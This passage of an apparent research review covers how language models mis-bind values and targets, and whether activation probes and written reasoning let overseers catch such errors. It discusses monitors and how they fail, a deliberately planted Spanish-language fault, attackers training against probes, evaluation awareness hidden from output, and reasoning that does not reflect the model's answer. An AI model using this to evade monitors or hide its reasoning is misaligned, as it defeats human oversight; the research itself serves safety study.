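To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected heads. This corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors in Llama-3.1-8B and broke none of its correct answers. A simpler version that used a fixed adjustment corrected only 13 of 491 in Qwen2.5-14B. Neither method is a practical remedy by itself, because a separate program must first determine which value is current.

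Multiple-choice tests can hide how often a model relies on outdated bindings. On one benchmark in which preferences change, Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same with and without answer options. Answers based on old preferences made up 82% of its errors when it answered freely but only 29% when it chose from a list.

### Long histories in frontier models

The newest models handle replaced values well but still fail when each change depends on the ones before it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates four kinds of update and tests Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on long sequences of each:

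| Kind of update | Example | What determines the final value | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | `let x = 4` | the only assignment | strong |
| Replaced | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the last assignment | strong |
| Self-referential | `x = x + 5` | every change since the last plain assignment | at chance by 10,000–64,000 tokens |
| Swapped | x and y trade values | every swap that moved the value | at chance by 10,000–64,000 tokens |

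To answer a question about a replaced value, a model only has to find the right line. For the last two kinds it has to calculate, and missing one line can change the result. Open models with 7 billion parameters did worse. They were about 90% accurate on replaced values in shorter texts, but at chance on swaps at every length. They also scored lower when the same updates appeared as spreadsheet edits.

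Guo and colleagues found a similar result with logs from an imaginary warehouse and a software project. Sixteen slots each hold one item, and 2,048 operations rotate the contents of two to four slots at a time. Some operations are canceled or apply only to a test copy. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the item in a given slot in 9 of 40 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 of 40. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents instead.

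In nine of Opus's 22 failures, the response ran out of space. In the other 13, it named an item that had been in the slot earlier. These 13 are weak evidence of stale binding, because with 16 items and hundreds of moves, nearly every item will have been in nearly every slot at some point, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value.

One of Opus's errors suggests that the model may also fail because there are so many steps, even if its procedure for each step is reliable. Opus worked backward from the end of the log and got 210 moves right. At operation 514 it should have gone from slot 8 to slot 14, but it stayed at slot 8 and followed the wrong item from then on. If moves are equally frequent throughout, tracing a whole log takes about 280 of them. Opus was right in 58% of the cases where it finished, which corresponds to roughly one slip in 500 moves if any slip spoils the answer.

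Many everyday updates don't form long chains like the ones in these logs. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had to choose a supplier or a schedule after a series of revised requirements. Each model gave the best answer on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and the remaining responses were unusable rather than wrong.

On the hardest tests in Yen and colleagues' collection, the frontier models that did well on recall often scored no better than simple guessing strategies. These tests involved following balls under swapped cups, counting piles of coins, and keeping a record of buy and sell orders, all in texts of 512,000 tokens. Models were told not to rely on code, and reasoning models had about 16,000 extra tokens to think, too few to write out every step of such a long text. Doubling this budget didn't help the open models in a follow-up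 test, but those texts were still 64,000 or 128,000 tokens long.

An agent that can run code could replay a warehouse log with a short script, but this is harder when the changes are scattered through emails and conversations. An up-to-date summary should help in both cases, as the perfect scores on final contents suggest. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) also argues that explicitly stored state outlasts a long context. But whoever writes the summary has to get the bindings right. None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in Kelly and colleagues' comparison, so the current limit may be higher.

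### Similar names and similar records

One might expect a model to confuse two people more often when their names are alike. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, tested this with lists of 300 records, about 20,000 tokens long, in which only one record answered the question. They kept the length constant and changed the other 299:

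| The other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject, different attribute | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different entity | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Entities with the same surname as the right one | 100% | 98.3% |

Records in the same format did the most harm, and shared surnames did almost none. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, seemed to do worse than the other two models, but 96% of its requests failed for technical reasons.

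A likely explanation is that the first name still identified the right person, so the test doesn't show how these models would handle two people with the same full name, or account numbers that differ in one digit. Enouen and Galhotra found that partly shared keys caused many more errors, but in small models with four-word keys.

Ghaffari and colleagues explain such errors by the number of competitors. Suppose each wrong record has a probability of 0.999 of scoring below the right one, independently of the others. The right record then beats 100 competitors 90% of the time and 300 competitors 74% of the time. If the wrong records' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score of the right record must grow roughly as

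$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

to keep accuracy constant as the number of competitors $N$ grows. That is a slow increase, from about $3.4\sigma$ for 300 competitors to $4.0\sigma$ for 3,000, so a model that distinguishes records a little more sharply could cope with a much longer list.

Their experiment on the number of competitors is too small to test the formula. GPT-4o had to find one fact among similar decoys in passages of different lengths, with ten trials at each length. It got all ten right with 100 surrounding sentences, and eight right at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Accuracy didn't fall any further after 300, which doesn't fit the theory well. But every wrong answer was one of the decoy values, so these were binding errors rather than invented values.

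### The right tool on the wrong target

A binding error can make an agent send a message to the wrong person or delete the wrong file. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested agents on 60 office tasks such as "email Alex about the launch", using five models, including Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the open Llama 3.3 70B. The agents also received records of people, documents, meetings and accounts. They never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong target in 24–26% of runs. A monitor that checked only whether the tool suited the request would have approved all of these actions.

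The simplest method's 26% error rate includes tasks in which the request was truly ambiguous. The researchers counted any action on these tasks as an error, although none of these four methods let the agent ask a question. The published rates imply that there were five such tasks, which account for 25 of the simplest method's 78 errors in 300 runs. Leaving them out lowers its error rate to about 19%.

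Another 40 errors came from tasks that involved time, such as moving the right launch meeting, where the simplest method failed in every run. Agents often picked an internal preparation meeting instead of the launch event. When five different models make the same choice every time, it may mean that the distractor is very strong, but it may also mean that the intended target was less clear than the researchers assumed. Only 13 errors involved people with the same name or projects that appeared in several systems, and none involved similar documents, accounts or near-duplicate records.

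Two other methods required agents to ask unless one target was clearly the best match. This eliminated wrong targets but reduced completed tasks from 74% to 32% with the first method and 26% with the second. The first method prevented 78 wrong actions but also 127 correct ones. Babu and Indukuri report that neither method asked unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible target. By their figures, at least a third of the first method's questions concerned similar documents, accounts or records, where agents that acted immediately had made no mistakes.

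## Can probes read bindings from activations, and do they survive a change of problem?

Before an agent emails the wrong Alex, its activations may already link the request to that person. A probe that could read this link, or binding, would let an overseer step in before the agent sent the email. For this to work, the binding has to be decodable, meaning a probe can recover it from the activations. The model also has to use that information, or the probe's reading reveals little about what the model will do. And the probe has to stay accurate on new combinations of people, files and accounts, because nobody can train it on all of them.

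### How a propositional probe works

An ordinary probe has a separate output for every possible answer, so it would need thousands of outputs to cover all pairings of even a few dozen names and attributes. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoided this by detecting names and attributes separately and then working out which belong together. If the text is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," their propositional probe takes three steps:

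1. Detectors for names, countries, foods and occupations scan the activations at every token. A detector has one direction for each word it covers. It reports the word whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation, or nothing if no inner product exceeds a threshold. Here the detectors find Greg, Laura, "nurse" and "physicist".
2. The probe compares each attribute with each name in the binding subspace, the part of activation space that contains the tags. "Nurse" is more similar to "Greg" than to "Laura".
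3. It links each attribute to the most similar name and outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

The hard part was finding the binding subspace. Feng and Steinhardt's earlier method gave the difference between two tags, but not the whole space in which tags vary. The new method starts with texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." The researchers moved the two people's tags to the point halfway between them and did the same for the two countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they shifted John's activations by a vector $x$ and Mary's by $-x$, and the countries' activations by $y$ and $-y$. Let $F(x, y)$ be the average probability that the model gives the right country. It starts at 0.5 and rises if $x$ and $y$ work as matching tags. The matrix of second derivatives,

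$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

therefore shows which pairs of directions create a binding. The researchers kept the 50 strongest of 5,120 directions and defined the similarity of two activations as

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

where the columns of $U$ are the 50 directions and $S$ contains their strengths.

The probe infers the relation from the attribute's category and never reads the relation itself. It outputs WorksAs because "nurse" is an occupation and each category of attribute goes with only one relation. For a bank transfer, a probe of this kind could link both accounts to the transfer without showing which one the money left and which it entered. Dai and colleagues propose their grid of entity and relation numbers as another basis for monitoring, and it might distinguish such cases. But the grid's position in activation space varies between contexts, so a probe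 fitted in one context might need adjusting in another.

### From templates to stories

Feng and colleagues worked mainly with the open model Tulu-2-13b. They trained the detectors on texts made from a fixed template, filled in with a random country, favorite food and occupation for each of two people. For the tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote such texts as short stories and then translated the stories into Spanish.

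The researchers compared the probe with asking the model questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" They measured how often each method got all six facts right and computed the Jaccard index, the number of facts shared by the output and the true set divided by the number that appear in either. The last four rows of the table come from tests in which the researchers made the model answer falsely.

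| Text | Probe, all six right | Probe, Jaccard | Questions, all six right | Questions, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Story | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Template, with an order to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Story, with the same order | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish story, with the same order | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
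| Spanish story, after training on wrong answers | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

Although the probe's index on the stories was 0.90, it made at least one mistake in 45% of them, usually getting about one of the six facts wrong. A payment monitor with that record would make a mistake on almost half of all six-part instructions. Even a probe that found every word but chose each pairing by coin toss would get about three of the six facts right and have an index of 3/9, or 0.33.

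Many of the mistakes came from missed words rather than wrong pairings. In the stories, the four detectors found exactly the right set of names, foods, countries and occupations 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in 68% of stories. The probe got everything right in 55%, so on that assumption it would have made every pairing correctly in about four fifths of the stories where it had the right words. The same calculation gives about three quarters for Spanish. Binding therefore transferred fairly well to new wording, although the researchers chose the detectors' thresholds using separate sets of stories and translations, which gave the probe some help with the new texts.

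### When the model answers falsely

In one test, Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. The model got all six facts right in only 4–7% of texts, though its Jaccard index of about 0.5 corresponds to roughly four correct facts out of six. The probe's output hardly changed. This is a fairly easy case for the probe, because the instruction only affects how the model should answer and gives it no reason to misread the text.

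The Spanish test is closer to sabotage. The researchers trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as somebody might do to plant a fault that English-speaking users wouldn't notice. The probe still recovered many of the facts, with an index of 0.68. But it got all six facts right in only 9% of texts, down from 26%, so the training had affected the activations as well as the answers. The training also wasn't designed to fool the probe, and an attacker who trained the model against the probe might reduce its accuracy further.

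A third test concerned gender bias. The texts stated the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female jobs, such as a female CEO, and the researchers then asked the model for the gender of one of them. Both the probe and the model's answers were less accurate when the facts went against the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both the binding and the answer the model gives afterwards. When bias has changed the binding, the probe and the answer can be wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the error. An overseer would need a separate reading of the text to notice it.

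### People and countries in crossed order

Changing a text's structure is a harder test for a probe than changing its wording. Feng and colleagues tested this with texts about two people and the countries they live in. The probe did well when the names came first and the countries followed in the same order, and when the second sentence put the country before the name, as in "Alice lives in France. Germany is where Bob lives." It also did well when a long description separated a name from its country. But when the text introduced Alice and Bob as friends and continued "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France," the probe got both facts right only 44% of the time.

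Pairing at random would give 25%, and pairing by order would give 0%. The binding subspace therefore seems to contain both the real binding and the order of the words. A model that relied on order numbers would have the same problem with the crossed sentence about jam and pie. In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. Accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers required a different person for each country, but that rule would fail when two people share a country or two invoices share an account.

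The model may cause some of the errors. When the text was "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France," the model often gave "Alice" as the name of both people. It didn't make this mistake on the sentences about friends, so the probe probably causes much of the error there.

The probe also worked poorly with a third person. Swapping activations within the binding subspace correctly exchanged any two of three people's countries, so the model uses what the subspace contains, but the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third. The researchers suggest that the subspace may include irrelevant directions, which would add noise to the probe's readings without preventing swaps. They also used gradient descent to find a subspace that swaps two people's bindings. The swaps worked, but when the probe used that subspace, its Jaccard index on the simple templates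 was 0.35, about the same as tossing coins.

### Wrong answers with a readable correct binding

In Feng and colleagues' tests, the model gave false answers because of an instruction, special training or a stereotype. Ordinary binding errors occur without any of these influences. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied whether the right binding is still readable after such an error, using a task similar to the one in Ravulapalli and Chadha's study of binding capacity. Each prompt lists eight entities with a one-word duty each, adds 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asks for one entity's duty. The pairs are random in every prompt, so neither the model nor the probe can rely on facts from training.

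The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token, chose the best layer using a second set of prompts, and measured accuracy on a third. Two models made too few errors to analyze. When the other 14 answered incorrectly, the probe identified the right duty 32% of the time on average. That is 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight duties in the prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.1 to 29.6 points.

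The probe therefore recovers the right binding more often than chance, but it is wrong in about two thirds of these cases. It recovered the right duty for 65% of the errors of OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, but for only 8% of those of Pythia-410M. Among the 14 models, it tended to recover the right duty for a larger share of errors in the more accurate ones. Ravulapalli and colleagues suggest that this share may be highest in the most accurate models, but their two most accurate models made too few errors to check.

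A probe could beat guessing without reading any binding, for example by favoring the last duty in the list. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. A probe that depended only on the list would give the same answer every time and be right exactly once in eight. The actual probes' answers changed with the question, and their accuracy averaged 0.371 above the one-in-eight baseline. They beat guessing on every model except Pythia-410M. In a separate test with four pairs on four models, changing the question made the probe switch to the new entity's duty 73–87% of the time and stay with the old one 10–13%.

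This control is convincing evidence that most of the probes read bindings. It is weaker evidence about the model's errors, because it combines prompts the model answers correctly with prompts it gets wrong. The probe may also be making better use of information already in the model's scores for the different answers, as with the gap between hidden states and output scores in earlier studies.

### Disagreement as an alarm

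An overseer can't know in advance which answers are wrong, but can compare each answer with the probe's reading. Ravulapalli and colleagues turn the comparison into a score:

$$c = p \,\big(2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{probe} = \text{output}] - 1\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's confidence, and the bracket is 1 if the probe and the model give the same answer and 0 otherwise. If the probe is 90% confident and agrees with the model, the score is 0.9. If it disagrees, the score is −0.9, which signals a likely error.

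Across the 16 models, this score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC on average. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, so the improvement came from comparing the two answers. The score also did 0.065 better than sampling the model's answer 16 times and checking how often the same one comes up.

The disagreement score's advantage over predictive entropy was only 0.025, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible answers, and requires no probe or access to activations. The average also combines very different results. Compared with the model's own confidence, the disagreement score was 0.269 better on Pythia-1.4B but 0.053 worse on Pythia-410M.

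An alarm that fires when the probe and the model disagree can correctly flag a model's error even when the probe is also wrong, as long as they output different wrong duties. If the model is right and the probe is wrong, the disagreement raises a false alarm.

### Correcting the answer

Correcting an error is harder, because the probe then has to name the right binding. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this on eight models, with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like text as a distraction. Whenever the probe and the output disagreed, they pushed the residual stream at the last token toward the probe's answer:

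$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{output}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{output}}\rVert}$$

Each $\mu$ is the average activation for prompts with that answer, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls the size of the push. Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved most, from 32% to 75%. Random pushes of the same size fixed only 2–18% of errors.

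The correction also changed some right answers to wrong ones, including 36% of those from Qwen2.5-1.5B. That model still gained about 10 points overall because it had so many errors to fix. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even a push toward the true answer corrected only 18% of errors, so a better probe would not have helped much there.

This experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses the decoded information, although Ravulapalli and colleagues treat it as a causal test of that information. The added vector points from one answer toward another, so it can change the output regardless of where the target answer came from. Changing only the binding, as in Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps, and checking that the answer changes to match would provide stronger evidence.

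In another version of the repair, which has the same limitation, the researchers took the pair the probe had read and added it to the prompt just before the question. This raised accuracy by about 20 points on average across six models. But it lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already right 94% of the time, by five points, apparently because the probe was less reliable than the model.

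### What happens when the problem changes

Ravulapalli and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of prompt, froze them and tested them on others. The table shows the disagreement score's AUROC minus that of the model's own confidence. "Amount" means the amount of distracting text, not the number of pairs.

| Model | Original prompts | New words | New distracting text | New amount | New words and text | New amount and text |
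|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.09 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

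With a single change, the advantage stayed positive in all six models and averaged 0.100, compared with 0.120 on the original prompts. With two changes, it averaged about 0.07, and in OLMoE-1B-7B the score became worse than the model's own confidence. OLMoE's probe had barely helped on the original prompts, so a small initial advantage might predict this failure, but one model is not enough to establish a rule.

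These figures measure how much better the disagreement score does than the model's confidence, so they could stay the same even if a change made both much less reliable. The result for new words is also hard to interpret, because the probes in the main experiment can only output duties from a fixed list.

The prompts in every column list separate pairs and ask for one of them, so none of the columns tests a new structure. Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the structure in two further tests. In the first, a later instruction overwrites a pair. In the second, a pair holds only within a stated part of the text. When Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, the probe was right 31% of the time in the first test and 28% in the second, close to guessing. With ordinary pairs, this model had been one of the easiest to read. Telling the model in the prompt that later instructions replace earlier ones didn't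 improve its accuracy.

By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B could usually still read a variable's current value after the model had answered with an old one. The models and tasks differ too much to say why the results differ. It is safer for an overseer to assume that a probe that works on a plain list of invoices and accounts needs a new test before anyone relies on it for instructions that a later email has amended.

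### New pairs of words

Even new words can make a probe fail if its training data had too little variety. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained probes on three models to distinguish who did something from who had it done to them, as in "The doctor treated the nurse." At the last token of the sentence, the probes were 98–99% accurate on the word pairs used in training.

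Dawlah and colleagues then trained the probes on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, and tested them on a third, such as driver and passenger. Accuracy at the last token fell to 28%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. They attribute this reversal to their test setup, since it occurred with every part of the activations they tried. At the word for the person in question, accuracy on new pairs was above chance, but only 59–64%.

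Training a probe on only two pairs of words does little to stop it from fitting those particular words. In Qwen3.6-27B, a probe on a small random part of the residual stream transferred better than one on the whole stream (71% against 59%), which suggests that the full-stream probe had fitted details of its training pairs. Its 98% score on familiar pairs did not reveal this problem. Feng and colleagues trained with 60 names and got much better transfer to new texts, although on a different task. Similarly, language models themselves recombine familiar parts better after more varied training.

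Dawlah and colleagues were mainly interested in a different kind of monitor, which translates a small part of the residual stream, called the workspace, into a list of words. Such a list would contain the same words whether the model plans to deceive its user or the user plans to deceive the model. They found little sign that the workspace distinguishes the two roles. Probes on it were right 57–59% of the time within familiar pairs, slightly less often than probes on a random part of the residual stream of the same size.

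The model may still depend on activations from which these probes can't read a binding. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's own word lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions caused almost no damage specific to binding. In the other two models, removing the most active directions caused no clear damage specific to binding.

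### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google developed the probes it already uses in Gemini to detect people asking for help with cyberattacks. These probes don't detect bindings, but they had to work despite similar changes between training and use. Length was the greatest difficulty, because probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

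Averaging is one cause. Suppose a probe gives 20 suspicious tokens a score of 5 each and every other token −1, and it raises an alarm if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, so the alarm goes off. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is about −0.99, and the same 20 tokens go unnoticed. One of the new designs takes the highest score instead:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \big[v_h^\top y_j\big]$$

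Here $y_j$ is the processed activation at token $j$, and each of the $H$ heads has its own direction $v_h$. This design helped on long prompts. But each head can take its highest score from a different token, so for a binding problem the sum could be high even if the relevant things appeared in unrelated parts of the text. The probe would work for bindings only if the activation at a single token already contained the link between them.

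Kramár and colleagues found that probes needed varied training data as well as a better design. They had some success with a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because those cases never reach the language model. The new methods also did little against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

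Anthropic has developed tools that describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it.

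Unlike a list of words, a sentence can express who deceives whom. But the training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true, so a description might still get the roles wrong. Dawlah and colleagues suggest testing these tools on their sentences about roles.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect activations has become more urgent, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

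## Does written reasoning show the bindings the model used?

An overseer who can't read bindings from activations may still be able to read them from the model's own writing. When a model writes "x = 7" or "invoice B: account 2", the binding is in plain text, where a monitor can check it and where the model itself can look it up. The hopeful argument for relying on this has four steps:

1. On hard problems, the model has to write down the bindings it needs.
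2. Later steps take their values from the text.
3. The binding in the text is therefore the one that produced the answer.
4. A monitor can read that binding and compare it with the prompt.

The argument is strongest for long calculations. A single binding is usually easy enough for a model to handle without writing anything.

### Listing entities first

Writing bindings down can help, as it did when models recombined familiar operations. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave two models 250 puzzles, each as both speech and text. The puzzles begin like "Alexis tells the truth. Shenna says Alexis tells the truth" and end by asking whether the last person tells the truth. A special prompt instructed the models to list the people, write down each claim, and then reason step by step.

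| Model | Speech, usual prompt | Speech, listing prompt | Text, usual prompt | Text, listing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.8% | 69.2% | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 50.8% | 75.2% | 91.6% | 87.2% |

With the usual prompt, accuracy for speech was close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The listing prompt raised accuracy by up to 24.4 percentage points, while allowing longer responses without it made almost no difference.

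Hsu and colleagues conclude that speech blurs the links between people and their claims. Phi-4's improvement is weak evidence for this, since the model may have failed on speech only because it didn't reason in writing. It wrote out its reasoning for text puzzles, but 97% of its responses to spoken ones were under 30 characters, mostly bare answers. A separate test on Qwen is more informative. Once the prompt fixed the answer format, listing entities added 6.4 points and step-by-step reasoning added 3.6, though the two differ by only seven puzzles.

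Qwen once changed "Ka" to "Cass" and "Inga" to "Ignatia" in its list, used the new names consistently, and answered correctly. The model can solve the puzzle with any labels, but a monitor has to work out that "Cass" refers to Ka.

### When does a model have to write a binding down?

Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the first layer only through the tokens the model writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

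Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this precise. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. They count simple operations with at most two inputs, so adding $n$ numbers has a depth of about $\log_2 n$, because many pairs can be added at once. For Gemma 3 27B with $T$ tokens of context, they calculate a depth of at most

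$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

which is 11,662 at the maximum length. This is an upper bound on what the network could do in theory, and says little about what it has learned to do.

Looking up one binding needs very little depth. Sanford and colleagues' result implies that even a chain of 13 hops can fit into five layers, so a transformer's design doesn't force it to write down which account belongs to invoice B. In practice models need written steps sooner, since the pretrained models in Jin and colleagues' tests could only follow chains of fewer than four lines. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a related measure has grown slowly across open models. But ordinary post-training doesn't affect that measure, which would stay the same even if a model learned to do more with its existing layers.

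In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) give an example of when a model starts to need written steps. They trained small transformers on synthetic math problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees per marsh and organs per manatee. A model that gave only answers, without written steps, solved every problem with up to four operations, 58% of those with ten, and 25% of those with fifteen. Always answering 0 would have solved about 15%.

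Another model, trained to write out steps from unrelated problems before answering, got 82% of problems within the training range right, compared with 88% for the answer-only model. So on short problems, the model could answer correctly even when its written steps came from a different problem.

### Does the model use the value it wrote?

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) tested whether changing a value in the written steps would change the rest of the calculation to match. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to multiply digit by digit. In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes the digit 1 and carries 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model used the new value as a program uses a variable, so that step became 67 and the final answer became 59,471 instead of 59,451.

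These interventions didn't always work. When the model was multiplying 7967 by 1, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave 7967 as the product, apparently because it had learned to copy any number multiplied by 1. The largest category of failed interventions involved shortcuts like this. In this example, a monitor would have seen a carry that didn't affect the product.

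A model may use text that no one else can read. Zhu and colleagues removed all the words from the reasoning steps, leaving only numbers and symbols, and the retrained model did at least as well. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the beginning of every worked solution in the training data, about a fifth of its tokens. The resulting model was as accurate as one trained on intact solutions, even on longer problems, though none of its own solutions passed an automatic check.

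Models also write steps that they no longer need. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared written steps with internal signs of which answer the model favored. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing plausible steps. Corrupting those steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while corrupting nearby or random steps reduced it more.

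### Two paths from prompt to answer

These results fit a general account of faithfulness by Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer. In faithful reasoning, information travels from $P$ to $C$ to $A$. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a direct path from $P$ to $A$, which the transformer's attention always leaves open. Faithful reasoning has to meet three conditions:

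- Sufficiency: the text determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: once the text is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- Necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

Suppose a payment agent always writes down the right account but pays from the account mentioned last. If the right account comes last in every test, the written account predicts the payment perfectly, so both $H(A \mid C)$ and $I(P; A \mid C)$ are zero and the reasoning looks sufficient and complete. If there are two accounts and the right one comes last only half the time, both quantities rise to 1 bit. Editing the written account would expose the problem in either set of tests, because the payment wouldn't change.

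Necessity therefore needs an intervention, which is expensive to repeat throughout training. Jia and colleagues approximate it with gradients. They measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change at each token, then add up the results to get totals $S_P$ for the prompt, $S_C$ for the reasoning and $S_A$ for the answer itself. The prompt's share is

$$\frac{S_P}{S_P + S_C + S_A}$$

A high share suggests a direct path. This measure was checked on two models whose answers had changed after a hint. One acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%, and the measure correctly ranked the first as more faithful. A measure of necessity that masked the reasoning ranked them in the wrong order. With only two models, though, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

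Jia and colleagues also tried to close the direct path during training. Their most consistent method lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to weight updates. A model trained this way on math problems followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained one. When it followed a hint, its reasoning usually contained the hint, while the ordinary model mentioned hints less and less.

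None of the three conditions requires the text to be true, so an agent can reason faithfully from a wrong binding.

### Right text, wrong answer

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports a case in which a model's final answer contradicted its written reasoning. Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C in a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again and ended its reasoning with "The answer is C." It then answered D. If we treat the answer as a variable, the model's output gave it a different value from the one assigned in the reasoning.

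The researchers challenged the model eight times on each question. On one set of general-knowledge questions, it eventually abandoned 12.0% of its initially correct answers. In 50.7% of those cases, the reasoning still reached the right answer when the model first gave a wrong one. With reasoning turned off, the model abandoned 30.1% of its initially correct answers, and whatever explanation it gave still supported the right answer in only 12.8% of those cases.

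Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning creates the gap between text and answer, but multiplying the paper's percentages gives a smaller effect. The text was right but the answer wrong on about 4% of questions without reasoning and 6% with it. The share of questions where the text had stopped supporting the right answer changed much more, falling from about 26% without reasoning to 6% with it. This fall accounts for most of the change in the paper's percentages.

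A monitor can catch such a mismatch by comparing the last line of the reasoning with the answer. As with probes, disagreement was more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. Making the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning spoiled 56% of the answers it was applied to and corrected 13%. The reasoning also mentioned the wrong options that users had suggested, and the model often adopted them.

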